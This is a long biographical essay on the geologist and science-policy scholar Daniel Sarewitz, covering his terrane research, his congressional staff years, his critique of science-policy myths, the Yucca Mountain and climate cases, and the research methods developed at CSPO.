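# Daniel Sarewitz: from geology to science policy at Arizona State University

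## From field geology to the House Science Committee

Daniel Sarewitz is an American geologist who became a critic of how the United States justifies and steers public research. His field is science policy, meaning government decisions about what research to fund, how to organise it, and how to use its results. He is professor emeritus of science and society at Arizona State University and co-director emeritus of the Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes (CSPO), a research group he helped found. He also edited the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. According to his CSPO biography page, *Daniel Sarewitz*, the questions he works on include how the organisation of research affects who benefits from it, and why know-how advances fast on some human problems and hardly at all on others.

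Before working for Congress, Sarewitz did fieldwork and published in geology journals. He then spent four years on the staff of the House of Representatives, among the people who vote on research funding and have to act on scientific advice. When he later argued that more research does not by itself make society better off, he was criticising a system that had trained him. His background does not make the criticism right, but it weakens the objection that such critics have never done research.

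### Training and research in geology

Sarewitz earned a bachelor's degree from Haverford College in 1978, a master's in geology from Oregon State University in 1983 and a doctorate in geological sciences from Cornell University in 1986. His entry in LittleSis, an online directory of people in public life, lists all three degrees, and his Arizona State University faculty profile confirms the doctorate.

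Two papers from these years deal with terranes. A terrane is a block of the Earth's crust, bounded by faults, whose rocks record a different history from those of neighbouring blocks. Moving plates carry terranes over long distances and add them to the edges of continents. *Geologic Mapping and Geochronology of the Heavens gate 7.5-Minute Quadrangle* (DeYoung, 2019) cites an earlier figure that terranes make up as much as 70 per cent of the mountain belt of western North America. The Seven Devils rocks of eastern Oregon and western Idaho, for example, began as part of an island arc, a chain of volcanoes in the ocean. The arc collided with the continent in the Mesozoic era, the age of the dinosaurs.

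Geologists had matched the Seven Devils rocks with Wrangellia, a much larger terrane best exposed on Vancouver Island and in Alaska. Sarewitz (1983), in *Seven Devils terrane*, doubted the match. Fossils and the magnetism locked into the rocks when they formed suggested that the two terranes could have started out near each other, but their Triassic rocks differed. The Seven Devils terrane was a volcanic arc in that period, while Wrangellian rocks of similar age include thick piles of non-arc basalt, some of it erupted under water. Sarewitz concluded that the two might once have been neighbours but were not parts of the same terrane.

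His longer study, with Daniel Karig, concerned Mindoro, an island in the western Philippines. In *Processes of allochthonous terrane evolution, Mindoro Island, Philippines*, Sarewitz and Karig (1986) divided the island into two blocks of different origin ("allochthonous" means that the rock has moved from where it formed). The North Palawan block broke away from southern China in the Oligocene, roughly 34 to 23 million years ago, as the South China Sea opened. On Mindoro it contains troughs where the stretching crust dropped between faults, and probable basalts from the rifting. The other block, which they named the Mindoro block, has a base of older metamorphic rock under layers from the late Cretaceous and the late Eocene. It had been intensely deformed several times, and its layers and structures do not match those of the North Palawan block.

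A steep shear zone, the Mindoro Suture, runs between the two blocks. It is a jumble of slices separated by branching faults, including altered rock from deep in the Earth and fragments of both blocks. Sarewitz and Karig interpreted it as a zone where the blocks had mostly slid past each other sideways through much of the middle Tertiary. In their reconstruction, the western side of the central Philippines was a sliding plate boundary in the early and middle Miocene, and by the late Miocene this motion had brought the two blocks side by side. They thought the motion of the plates then probably changed and the crust began to shorten. The suture locked, and it has since acted as a rigid wall against which the layers of the North Palawan block pile up.

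Based on this one island, they suggested that island arcs in general may largely break up through this sideways movement before any of the pieces reach a continent.

The paper by Sarewitz and Karig has 45 citations in the Scopus database. The idea that Mindoro is a composite island has lasted better than any particular map of its parts, which other geologists have continued to revise. Some treat all of Mindoro as a fragment of Palawan, which would rule out a second block with a separate origin. *Geology of northwestern Mindoro and its offshore islands* (2012) describes how the models went from one terrane to three over four decades. That study identifies two in the northwest of the island, a slab of former ocean floor and a belt of metamorphic rock.

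### The Idaho rancher

Decades later, Sarewitz explained what fieldwork had taught him by telling Zócalo Public Square about a rancher he met in Idaho. It was the summer of 1979, his first field season as a graduate student, and he needed permission to cross the rancher's land. The two men sat down and talked for three or four hours. The election between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan was approaching. Sarewitz was, by his own description, a liberal Democrat or somewhere to the left of one, and the rancher was very conservative. The rancher made a staunch case for owning a handgun, which Sarewitz thinks he had probably never heard anyone do before. He also found the man warm and likeable.

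Sarewitz says that "the humanizing of the other" has been a theme of his dealings with the world ever since, and he acknowledges that the rancher may have been just as baffled by him. He was recalling a single conversation some forty years later, after building a career on the politics of disagreement, and his memory may have made it neater. The account still illustrates his attitude, because he does not describe the rancher as someone who lacked information and needed a scientist to supply it.

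In the same interview, Sarewitz recalls being the only pupil in his class at school willing to argue against sending people to the Moon. He argued that the country should spend the money on education and equity instead. He has since changed his mind about Apollo, because he now thinks that shifting the money would not have made much difference and would have been politically impossible anyway. He still believes that nearly every position has a reasonable opposing one.

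### A fellowship in George Brown's office

A congressional science fellow is a scientist sponsored by a scientific society to work for a year on the staff of a member or committee of Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the largest general society of American scientists, coordinates the program, and societies for particular disciplines sponsor their own fellows. Around the time of the 1993–94 class, Physics Today reported that between 120 and 150 congressional offices were considering taking a fellow, but only about 25 fellows were available.

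Sarewitz held the Geological Society of America's fellowship in 1989–1990, in the office of Representative George E. Brown Jr., a California Democrat. Fellows could work on subjects far from geology. According to the list of past fellows in the society's *CSF reports*, the fellow before him worked for Representative Richard Gephardt, and the one after him for a Senate judiciary subcommittee on technology and law.

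Most fellowships end after the year, but Sarewitz stayed until 1993. According to the publisher's note on *Frontiers of Illusion* (1996), his book on the myths of science policy, he went from the fellowship to a post as science consultant to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Brown became the committee's chairman in 1991, and CSPO describes Sarewitz as Brown's principal speechwriter.

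Brown was an unusual chairman to write for. He wanted public money for science and had strong views about what it was for. He had a physics degree from the University of California at Los Angeles, and he had opposed the war in Vietnam early, as a new congressman in 1963. In *Rep. Brown*, an interview from before Brown became chairman, Powledge adds that he helped lead a successful drive in Congress for a moratorium on anti-satellite weapons tests. He also backed physics students and professors who pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. In the same interview, Brown worried that military needs were crowding out civilian research at NASA.

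### The postwar bargain and Brown's challenge to it

The system that Brown oversaw dated from the end of the Second World War. In July 1945, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, delivered a report called *Science, the Endless Frontier* to President Truman. Bush wanted the government to keep funding research in peacetime, especially basic research, which scientists do to understand something, with no particular use in mind. He also wanted scientists to decide which projects to fund. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, following a modified version of his plan.

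People associate Bush's report with what is here called the postwar bargain, in which government pays for research, scientists choose and judge it, and society expects benefits in return. The bargain depends on the claim that nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful. According to this argument, a country does best to support good scientists and let them follow their own questions, and useful results will come. A politician who accepts this doesn't need to ask what a given project is for.

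For four decades the Cold War made the question even easier to avoid. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the year Brown took over the committee. In the January 1995 issue of *GSA Today*, the Geological Society of America's magazine, the geologist Fred Donath recalled that national security had dominated the funding of major scientific initiatives throughout the Cold War. He warned his colleagues that science would now have to show its relevance to society's concerns.

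Brown gave a version of his own answer on 12 March 1993, at a meeting about a report on scientific advice by the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government. The American Institute of Physics printed extracts in its bulletin *Rep. George Brown Offers Views on Science Policy Advice* (1993). Brown began by saying that scientists should take more part in politics and that too few policymakers understood science, which his audience would have welcomed. He then told them that the objectivity that serves science well does not carry over easily into policy, partly because of ignorant or self-serving politicians and partly because of the scientific method itself.

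Brown argued that the appeal to objectivity can lead legislators to do nothing, either because it produces a gridlock of rhetoric or because it keeps alive the hope that more research will bring better predictions. He thought legislators had enough information overall but lacked reliable new information they could use. He complained that advisers who strive to be accurate and comprehensive often end up "irrelevant, impractical, untimely, and incomprehensible". He said that science is strong on understanding and weak on prediction, yet politicians keep asking it for predictions. He feared that such expectations would one day turn the public against science.

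As an alternative he proposed small, adaptive programmes, in which policymakers and scientists would agree on a goal, take a modest step towards it and adjust as they went. Because each decision is modest, a wrong one does limited harm, so nobody has to wait for scientists to agree on a controversial question or forecast the distant future. The approach does require research with a mission, closely tied to the policy process.

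Brown departed from the bargain with that last condition. If research has to inform the next step of a policy, someone other than the researcher has a say in what is studied. Defenders of the older arrangement could fairly answer that an agenda tied to today's policy will miss discoveries nobody thought to ask for, which was Bush's case for basic research. The extracts from Brown do not answer that objection, though he was discussing scientific advice and not the whole research budget. His scheme also depends heavily on errors being small, and some are not. Choosing a site for radioactive waste requires committing to a view of how the rock will behave for thousands of years, and the decision is hard to reverse.

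How much of the speech came from Sarewitz is unknown. He was Brown's principal speechwriter in this period, but AIP printed the text under Brown's name and credited nobody else. The speech clearly overlaps with Sarewitz's later work, including a co-edited book on prediction in environmental decisions and an essay with "an excess of objectivity" in its title, both published in 2000 and listed on his Arizona State University profile. Sarewitz may have given Brown these ideas or learned them from him, and after four years of working together, neither might have known which. Brown warmly endorsed *Frontiers of Illusion*.

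### The Institute for Environmental Education

Sarewitz's work for the House ended in 1993. In his next known post, a year or more later, he returned to the Geological Society of America as director of its Institute for Environmental Education. He started between early 1995 and the spring of 1996. The January 1995 issue of the Society's magazine reported that Donath, who had run the Institute for four years, had resigned and that the Society's executive director would fill in temporarily. The publisher's note on *Frontiers of Illusion*, which came out in May 1996, describes Sarewitz as the Institute's director. It is less certain when he left, but by 1999 he was helping to found CSPO.

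The Institute's task was to connect geologists with the public on environmental matters and to promote the "application of geology to the wise use of Earth". It ran an annual forum at the Society's main meeting. The 1994 forum in Seattle presented scientific, economic and legal views on subjects such as earthquake prediction and low-level radioactive waste disposal. The Institute was also building a network of geologists willing to speak in public or to journalists, and taught them how to get a story into the news.

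Donath did all this because he thought that geology was becoming a predictive science, imprecise but still the best means of forecasting events such as earthquakes and landslides, and that legislation suffered because geologists had so little part in drafting it. His remedy was to teach the public what geology had to offer. Two years earlier, Brown had told scientists that policymakers already had plenty of information and that prediction was science's weak side. Sarewitz, who had been Brown's speechwriter at the time, now took charge of an organisation whose first director had held nearly the opposite view.

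The Institute lost its independence soon after he left. In October 2001 the Society was planning to move it into a new department for education and outreach. Victor Yannacone, an environmental lawyer who had taught one of the Institute's workshops, protested in a memo, *An obituary for the IEE at the GSA* (2001), that the move would smother it.

Sarewitz kept ties to geology. According to Arizona State University, he sat on a National Research Council committee on the future of the US Geological Survey in 1999–2000 and was the Geological Society's distinguished speaker on geology and public policy in 2002–2003.

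## The case against the myths of science policy

Sarewitz published *Frontiers of Illusion* in 1996, three years after he left the House committee. He argued that federal money had advanced science and technology at an astonishing pace over the previous half-century, but society's problems had become harder to solve. Scientists and politicians still prescribed more research for climate change, poor health care and economic inequality. He blamed this on five beliefs he called myths, which he thought served the professional and political interests of scientists and often failed everyone else.

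### The five myths

The myth of infinite benefit is the belief that more science and technology will always bring more public good. It helps anyone asking for a research budget, because it implies that no budget is ever big enough. Sarewitz objected that the benefits depend on who can use the results and pay for them. In *Science Policy in Its Social Context* (2004), Sarewitz, Foladori and two other co-authors reported that more than 90 per cent of people with AIDS could not afford the drugs available in rich countries, and that the income gap between the richest and poorest fifths of humanity had grown from 30 to 1 in 1960 to 74 to 1 by the end of the 1990s. They complained that governments justify research by the growth it will bring and ignore the unemployment and inequality that may come too, though they did not claim that science caused the income gap.

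The AIDS example has held up well. By 2023 about three-quarters of people with HIV were taking antiretroviral drugs, but that took price cuts, generic manufacture and foreign aid, years after the research had succeeded. The income figures are weaker evidence, because the ratio can widen even while incomes at the bottom rise.

According to the myth of unfettered research, any scientifically sound line of basic research is as likely to benefit society as any other. Academic scientists gain from this belief because it implies that nobody else needs to choose their subjects. Sarewitz replied that research has always been constrained, from outside by politics and money, and from inside by, among other things, what he called the "maleness" of the system. In *Science and Environmental Policy* (2000), he took an example from geology, his former field, and asked whether geologists would have discovered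 plate tectonics without the seafloor maps and worldwide network of earthquake sensors that were funded because of the Cold War.

The example also supports his opponents' case, since geologists used those data to answer questions the military had not asked. In The New Atlantis' *Correspondence* (2017), Michael Merrifield, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, defended curiosity-driven research against Sarewitz's later essay "Saving Science". He repeated J. J. Thomson's remark that government laboratories in the Stone Age would have made wonderful stone axes while nobody discovered metals. This is a good argument against tying every grant to a known need, but it does not show that all curiosity-driven research is equally promising. Sarewitz did not want to abolish such research. In a footnote to *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he wrote that he was arguing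 neither for nor against basic research, and that society would need many kinds of research to pursue its goals.

The myth of accountability is that scientists meet their responsibilities to the public as long as peer review and other quality controls work. It leaves scientists answerable mainly to each other. Sarewitz pointed out that these controls deal with outputs, such as papers and patents, and not with how research changes people's lives. In *Social Change and Science Policy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997), he listed improvements that came partly from outsiders. AIDS patients helped change how researchers ran clinical trials, and campaigners reduced the bias towards male subjects in trials for diseases that affect both sexes.

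The myth of authoritativeness is the belief that scientific information can provide an objective basis for settling political disputes. It gives scientists influence and funding, and lets politicians call for more research when they would rather not take a position. Sarewitz tested the myth on DNA fingerprinting in court, climate change and the ozone layer. Ozone is the hardest case for him, because governments did agree to phase out the chemicals destroying it. He said they got this right "by accident". In his later account, diplomats were ready to act before scientists had answered the main questions, and the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes. "Accident" is too strong a word, because nobody would have known about the danger without the chemists. Sarewitz accepts that scientists can discover a problem, but he denies that their findings resolve the conflict that follows.

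The last myth, the endless frontier, takes its name from Bush's report. It treats new knowledge as separate from its moral and practical consequences, so scientists can take credit for the benefits while society answers for the harms. Sarewitz argued that nobody can separate knowledge from its consequences so neatly, because discoveries enter a society that already has a distribution of wealth and power. He was still making this argument in 2020, in the editorial *The Science Policy We Deserve*.

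The reviewer in *Isis*, a journal of the history of science, found the book clear and cogent but "not historically textured". The criticism is fair, because it is hard to say who held these myths in such a pure form. In 1997 Sarewitz attributed to Bush the idea that scientific progress leads inevitably and automatically to social progress. In *Necessary but not Sufficient?* (2020), he read Bush more carefully, as considering basic research necessary for national well-being but not a guarantee of it. A legislator who holds this weaker view could accept most of Sarewitz's evidence and still vote for a bigger research budget.

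His criticism applies better to the lobbying than to Bush. In May 2004, for example, a university research association bought an advertisement in the *Washington Post* to ask for more undirected basic research and promise innovations "like solar energy".

### Remedies and a warning

Sarewitz ended the book by suggesting more diversity in science, more attention to the human element in research, "honest brokers" to mediate between science and politics, democratic influence over research, and a global research community that included poorer countries. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who came to write frequently with Sarewitz, later wrote a book called *The Honest Broker*.

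The 1997 article develops the democratic suggestion. American scientists had feared budget cuts of 20 to 30 per cent, but the latest plans implied cuts of about 10 per cent over five years. Sarewitz warned them not to relax. He saw three changes in American society that could reduce public support for them: interest groups were trying to influence research, many people felt that they had no control over new technology, and inequality was growing. He wrote that information technology brought growth and convenience but also weakened local institutions and relationships, and that the resulting discontent could strengthen movements hostile to science. People who had lost good factory jobs might conclude that publicly funded research was not meant to benefit them. So might African Americans, whose life expectancy was about six years shorter than that of white Americans and had fallen during the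 1980s, while medical researchers concentrated on diseases of old age and affluence.

Many scientists thought that better science education would cure such hostility. Sarewitz responded by citing European surveys in which the countries with the highest scientific literacy were also the most sceptical about science. Because these surveys compare whole countries, they cannot show that learning science makes a person sceptical, but they are evidence against education as a simple cure.

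He proposed that universities promote researchers for helping communities as well as for publishing, and he supported a national forum where the public could help set research goals. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain had already held citizen conferences on biotechnology and other subjects. He expected scientists to object by citing Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose false theories Stalin's government imposed on biology. He replied that Lysenko had risen under a dictatorship, which is different from democratic control. He worried more that the richest and best-organised interest groups would take over the agenda.

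The loss of support did not come soon. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003.

### An excess of objectivity

The myth of authoritativeness led to his best-known work. In 2000 Sarewitz, Pielke and Radford Byerly Jr. edited *Prediction: Science, Decision Making, and the Future of Nature*, a collection on what happens when governments rely on scientific forecasts. One of its cases is a 1985 forecast by government seismologists, who gave a 95 per cent probability that a mid-sized earthquake would strike the Parkfield section of the San Andreas fault by 1993. It had still not struck when Sarewitz wrote his 2004 paper. He concluded that the figure had described the seismologists' confidence more than the fault. He also thought that they could be so confident because few people lived nearby, and that a similar forecast for San Francisco would have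 attracted more critics and ended up less certain. The earthquake came in September 2004.

Sarewitz's 2000 essay and 2004 paper contain the full argument. He wrote the essay after the "science wars", in which some sociologists claimed that scientists construct facts through their dealings with each other, and many natural scientists reacted furiously. Sarewitz thought both sides could be right, but for the sake of argument he granted the scientists' premise that research produces reliable facts about the real world.

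He then argued that nature is too complex for anyone to combine all these facts into a single picture. A geologist who studies ancient sediments and ice can see that the climate has sometimes changed abruptly, but can say little about why. An atmospheric scientist builds models from the causes at work in the present-day climate, and in 2000 those models could not reproduce the abrupt changes. Both are doing good science, but nobody can take account of every fact about a problem as large as climate change. Everyone has to choose which facts to use, and their values affect the choice, so people with opposed political positions can each find sound evidence for their views. Sarewitz called this an "excess of objectivity". If he is right, more research gives each side more evidence to use.

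He also suspected that scientists' disciplines are connected to their values. In 2001 two ecologists, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, considered the work worthless because of its laboratory methods. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plants, thought the first half was well supported. Sarewitz took the disagreement as a sign that each scientist was judging the work by the concerns of their own discipline. But Snow also thought the second half was poor, so the two disciplines shared more standards than his argument suggests.

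Sarewitz argues that uncertainty in a political controversy comes largely from the lack of fit between different bodies of knowledge, whereas officials usually treat it as a gap in knowledge that research will fill. Uncertainty tends to grow as the stakes rise, because more disciplines and institutions get involved.

### The water under Yucca Mountain

His most detailed example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury its most radioactive waste. Water can corrode the containers and carry radioactive material away, so hydrologists needed to know the percolation flux, the volume of water that passes through a given area of rock each year. They express it as a depth in millimetres per year. Sarewitz took the history from Daniel Metlay's chapter in *Prediction*.

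| Period | Basis of the estimate | Flux (mm per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Field studies | 4 to 10 |
| The next decade or so | Expert judgement, computer models and laboratory experiments | 0.1 to 1 |
| After tunnelling into the site | Combined estimates of seven outside experts | 1 to 30 (95 per cent range) |

The low estimates mattered because they implied that the site was dry enough to meet federal safety standards. By the mid-1990s almost everyone involved accepted them. But the project was politically controversial, and two outside bodies were reviewing the work of the Department of Energy, which ran it. Under this pressure, the department dug a tunnel so that scientists could sample the rock at the depth of the planned repository. Water there contained radioactive isotopes from early Cold War nuclear weapons tests. The water had therefore travelled 300 metres down from the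 surface in less than fifty years, which suggested a flux perhaps ten times higher than the models had indicated. Later attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results. Sarewitz concluded that after twenty years of research the uncertainty seemed only to have increased.

A wider range can also be better. The experts' final range includes all of the first estimate and barely overlaps the second, so the narrow range of the intervening years was probably false precision, which further research exposed. Metlay argued that the figures were low because scientists at the department's laboratories had little incentive to question a number that kept the project moving. This supports Sarewitz's claim that institutions shape uncertainty. It gives less support to the claim that researchers in different disciplines see different truths, because everyone was trying to estimate the same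 flow of water.

The new findings also affected policy. As *Underlying YM Interplay of Geology and Policy* describes, when the geology proved less reassuring than policymakers had hoped, they turned to engineering instead of waiting for the uncertainty to shrink. In July 2002 President George W. Bush signed a resolution that let the department apply for a licence to build. Sarewitz credited this to Republican control of the government and doubted that it would end the dispute. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application.

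### Values first

Sarewitz argued that if research cannot settle such disputes, politicians should settle the conflict over values first and then ask what science can contribute. His model was the 2000 presidential election. Florida's certified count put George W. Bush 537 votes ahead of Al Gore, while more than 175,000 ballots remained uncounted because they seemed to show no vote or too many. Sarewitz imagined that if experts had been given the problem, statisticians would have studied the voting machines and psychologists the ballot design, and they would soon have been arguing about methods and each other's politics. Instead, the courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most Americans accepted the new president without agreeing on the true count.

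The comparison has a weakness. Once a court decides who becomes president, the true count loses most of its practical importance, but a ruling can't change how fast water moves through rock. If politicians choose the wrong figure, people may be drinking contaminated water centuries later.

Sarewitz gives a better example, genetically modified food. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country could restrict such food only if it had scientific evidence of risk. But in many European countries, most people told pollsters they would not buy it even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. They distrusted multinational companies and worried about the future of their farms and landscapes. Those concerns were not grounds for a restriction under the rules, so opponents had to argue about risk.

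As a remedy, he suggested a "quiet period" when a controversy reaches gridlock. During that time, anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum, scientist or not, would have to declare the values and private interests behind it. He admitted that the idea might look frivolous, and he did not explain who would enforce it. Its practical purpose was to make politicians defend inaction openly, since they could no longer wait for the next study.

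Scientists would keep two jobs, warning of new problems and checking whether policies work. Sarewitz saw acid rain as an example of how this could happen. Congress funded a ten-year, $600 million research programme, which produced excellent science but no consensus on what to do. The political settlement of 1990 owed little to the programme's findings. It relied on tradable pollution permits, which eased Midwestern lawmakers' fears about costs. Once that policy was in place, researchers had the clear task of measuring its effects.

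### Climate change

Critics can reply that agreed science settles more than this argument implies, and climate change is their best case. In 2000 Sarewitz described the expert consensus behind calls for international action as "illusory", citing as evidence an email exchange from 1997. Six prominent scientists, including John Holdren of Harvard, had drafted a statement in which they said that "global climatic disruption" was under way and called for prompt cuts in emissions. Tom Wigley, a leading climate modeller, objected that "disruption" had no scientific basis and that the signatories were not experts on climate. Holdren answered that ecologists, oceanographers and energy analysts had relevant expertise too.

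Sarewitz saw two legitimate views of nature in conflict. But both men appealed to the same reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They disagreed about the strength of one word and the speed of the response, not about whether the planet was warming.

Researchers have also resolved some of the disagreements he relied on. In 2004 he noted that satellites showed less warming than thermometers on the ground, which gave sceptics a credible fact to use. A US government review found in 2006 that errors in the satellite and balloon records explained most of the mismatch. He also noted that the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for more than two decades. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed it to a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

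Sarewitz argued in the 2004 paper that settling the temperature records would not really solve anything, because people worry about the consequences of warming, and each further question brings its own competing facts. He is right that measurements cannot determine how much a country should spend on future generations. Still, agreed facts can remove some positions from the debate. The blog post *on the darwinian nature of bunk* (2010) offers a version of his argument that allows for this, in which people whose values conflict with mainstream science look for genuine research at some distance from it. On that view, some evidence is more central, and some facts deserve more weight than others.

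As Sarewitz said, politicians on both sides claim that science supports them. Demeritt (2006) quotes a speech in which Senator James Inhofe promised to base decisions on "sound science" and called climate change a hoax.

Sarewitz had also seen scientists defend the promise that research would bring certainty. From 2001 to 2003 he served on a National Research Council panel whose report was to include the words "Characterizing and Reducing Uncertainties" in its title. The panel's draft warned that more research might not soon reduce the uncertainty in climate projections. Reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the report would not be published unless the panel removed such statements. The published version does not discuss the issue, and the word "uncertainty" does not appear in its title. This is Sarewitz's own account of a dispute his side lost, but he quotes the memos.

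He and Pielke argued for a climate policy that gave more attention to the damage weather already does, beginning with "Breaking the Global Warming Gridlock" in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 2000. His publication list at CSPO includes more than a decade of their joint work on climate policy. In the autumn of 1998, less than a week before delegates met in Buenos Aires to negotiate emissions, Hurricane Mitch killed more than 10,000 people in Central America. Sarewitz wrote that emergency preparation and better land-use planning could have greatly reduced the losses. He cited research that attributed the rising cost of disasters mainly to where and how people live, and he expected the emission cuts in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to have no noticeable effect on the harm from disasters.

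Such preparation protects people whatever caused the storm, and it is easier to agree on than a treaty. But it does not slow the warming, so it cannot replace cuts in emissions. Sarewitz did not oppose cleaner energy, and he complained that the federal government was spending about four times as much on basic climate research as on renewable energy research.

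## Building a research centre at Columbia and Arizona State

While he was making these arguments, Sarewitz was running a research centre. The work gave him a chance to answer his critics' question of how a government should decide what research to fund if the usual case for funding it is wrong.

The idea goes back to his time on the House staff, when he heard Michael Crow testify. Crow, who has a doctorate in science and technology policy, said science's problem was how the country organised the institutions that spent the money, not how much money they had. Sarewitz had never heard a witness say this in public. He recalls in ASU News' *Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes celebrates 25 years* (2024) that American science policy was then "entirely input driven".

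Crow later became executive vice provost of Columbia University, where he directed research strategy. He set up the Center for Science, Policy, and Outcomes there and secured its funding, and Sarewitz became its founding director. Crow insisted on the comma after "Science" because he did not want another centre for science policy in the usual sense. For him the key word was "outcomes", meaning what research changes in people's lives.

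Sources disagree about when the centre was founded. CSPO's biography page *Michael M. Crow* and *A New Era*, a 2013 editorial in Issues in Science and Technology, both give 1998. Sarewitz's CSPO profile gives 1999, which fits the centre's celebration of its 25th anniversary in December 2024. Crow may have set up the centre in 1998, and its work may have begun a year later.

The Center belonged to Columbia, but Sarewitz had his office in Washington. Crow became president of Arizona State University in July 2002, and CSPO moved there in 2003, probably because Crow, its founder and patron, had left Columbia. Arizona State also suited it, since Crow was reorganising the university around practical problems that cut across disciplines.

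Sarewitz was still director in 2007, but by the end of 2008 he was co-director with David Guston, a political scientist who had come from Rutgers University. He also ran the Washington office, which tried to increase CSPO's influence on federal policy. One of its programmes, Science Outside the Lab, takes young scientists to Washington to see how officials and legislators make decisions about research. Early supporters of CSPO included private foundations, Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution and Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons.

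### Three ways to choose research

In CSPO's *New Tools for Science Policy*, the centre's researchers say that the question "How do we know if we are doing the right research?" should drive science policy. They call their answer, a set of several methods, preliminary and inadequate. Sarewitz helped to develop the three best-known methods.

Real-time technology assessment means studying the social effects of a technology while engineers are developing it, so that the findings can still change it. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) proposed the method in *Real-time technology assessment*, seven years after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment. They thought such offices usually assessed inventions too late, when they could only advise society on how to cope with them. Researchers in the Netherlands had already tried to feed social concerns back into design, and Guston and Sarewitz wanted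 to go further by including social scientists in the research programme from the start.

Their example was nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of atoms. In 2001 the US government was spending more than $400 million on it and promising sweeping benefits, while the computer entrepreneur Bill Joy warned of disaster from machines that could copy themselves. Guston and Sarewitz argued that nobody had to establish in advance who was right. A research programme could take the small, adjustable steps that George Brown had recommended in 1993, just as towns prepare for hurricanes without knowing when the next one will come.

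The method has four parts, which are meant to run at the same time.

| Activity | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical case studies | The history of similar technologies, such as genetically modified crops | Likely patterns of public response |
| Research program mapping | Publication records and interviews with researchers | A picture of who is working on what, and where the gaps are |
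| Communication and early warning | News coverage and opinion surveys | Public hopes and fears, and how they are changing |
| Technology assessment and choice | Scenarios, discussed by researchers and members of the public | Revised scenarios and, perhaps, different research decisions |

Suppose chemists design tiny crystals whose pores trap pollutants, and propose to release them into dirty air. Surveys would probably show that people worried about breathing them in. The assessors would write a scenario describing the crystals' effects, then bring the chemists and members of the public together to work out alternatives. Back in the laboratory, the chemists might choose a different design or research question, and interviews and diaries would record whether they did.

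Guston and Sarewitz called this a testable hypothesis, but the test is weak without comparison laboratories. Researchers often change their plans, and a diary can't show what they would have done if nobody had asked them. Guston and Sarewitz also foresaw difficulties because nanotechnology was already too large for a single assessment and people seldom take an interest in a product before it exists.

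The method was soon tried on a large scale at Arizona State's Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which the National Science Foundation began to fund in October 2005. Guston led the centre, and Sarewitz was among the investigators. In 2008 its researchers helped run a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement at six sites around the country. Erik Fisher, another member, sent social scientists into laboratories to question researchers regularly about their decisions as they made them. He reported that some laboratories improved their safety practices and waste disposal, and some researchers came up with new experiments. This is the best evidence that the approach can affect research, though it concerns daily laboratory work and not the purpose of a whole programme. According to a conference listing on NomadIT, a programme at the University of Michigan has developed the case-study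 method further and now uses it to assess emerging technologies.

Public value mapping is a method for judging a research programme by the public goals it was meant to serve instead of by its economic return. Sarewitz worked on it with Barry Bozeman, a specialist in public policy. In *Public values and public failure in US science policy* (2005), they complained that economic reasoning had replaced the questions "why?" and "to what end?" with "how much?" An analyst using their method collects the goals that officials gave when they asked for the money, then examines whether the research, and the institutions that would have to apply it, could plausibly achieve them. The analyst can then judge where the programme is likely to fail the public, even if it succeeds commercially. For example, a company might profit from genetically modified seeds that grow into sterile plants, while farmers lose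 the ability to save seed for the next year.

The method is harder to apply when politicians justify research with several goals at once, as they often do. If they promise that cancer research will both save lives and create jobs, the analyst has to make a political choice about how much each promise counts. Bozeman and two colleagues had applied the method to breast cancer research in 2003, according to his slides for the Farm Foundation. The National Science Foundation then paid Sarewitz to develop it between 2007 and 2011. According to CSPO's *Public Value Mapping*, the project led to six papers in the journal *Minerva*, which CSPO would itself class as outputs rather than outcomes. All six were by the centre's current and former faculty and students.

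The third method compares the research that scientists supply with the research that people need. *The neglected heart of science policy* (Sarewitz and Pielke, 2007) gives an example from medicine, where only about 10 per cent of the world's biomedical research budget went to the diseases that caused about 90 per cent of the world's health problems. Sarewitz and Pielke argued mainly against the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had claimed in 1962 that scientists do best when they coordinate their own work, like traders in a free market. They replied that successful innovation nearly always involves steady communication between the producers and users of knowledge. American agricultural research stations, for instance, worked closely with farmers, although many scientists resisted this at first.

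To apply the scheme, an analyst maps the research under way in a field, finds out what decision-makers want and could use, and compares the two. Pielke later described the possible mismatches. People may want information that nobody produces, not realise that such information would help them, or ignore useful results that already exist. If nobody needs a certain kind of research and nobody is doing it, that counts as a success.

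Pielke also reported on a long trial in Australia, described by Leith and colleagues in 2018, in which they worked with regional planners preparing for climate change. Most of the planners seemed to benefit, and many spoke of growing courage to lead such work in their organisations. But the main shortage turned out to be of people with the knowledge and ability to act, more than of information. This finding was somewhat awkward for the scheme, which began by treating information as the thing in demand. Researchers have also applied the scheme to their own field. At a US-Norwegian workshop, the University of Colorado's *Reconciling the Supply of and Demand for Research*, they asked how scholars of science policy could be more useful to policymakers.

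No funding agency moved money from one line of research to another in any of these trials, although the methods were designed to inform such decisions.

### When technology can fix a problem

Sarewitz's other main subject in these years was what technology can do for people. In 2003 he, Christina Desser and the physicist and novelist Alan Lightman edited *Living with the Genie*, a collection of essays on whether people can control the powers that technology gives them. He contributed an essay on science and happiness and, with Edward Woodhouse, one on nanotechnology.

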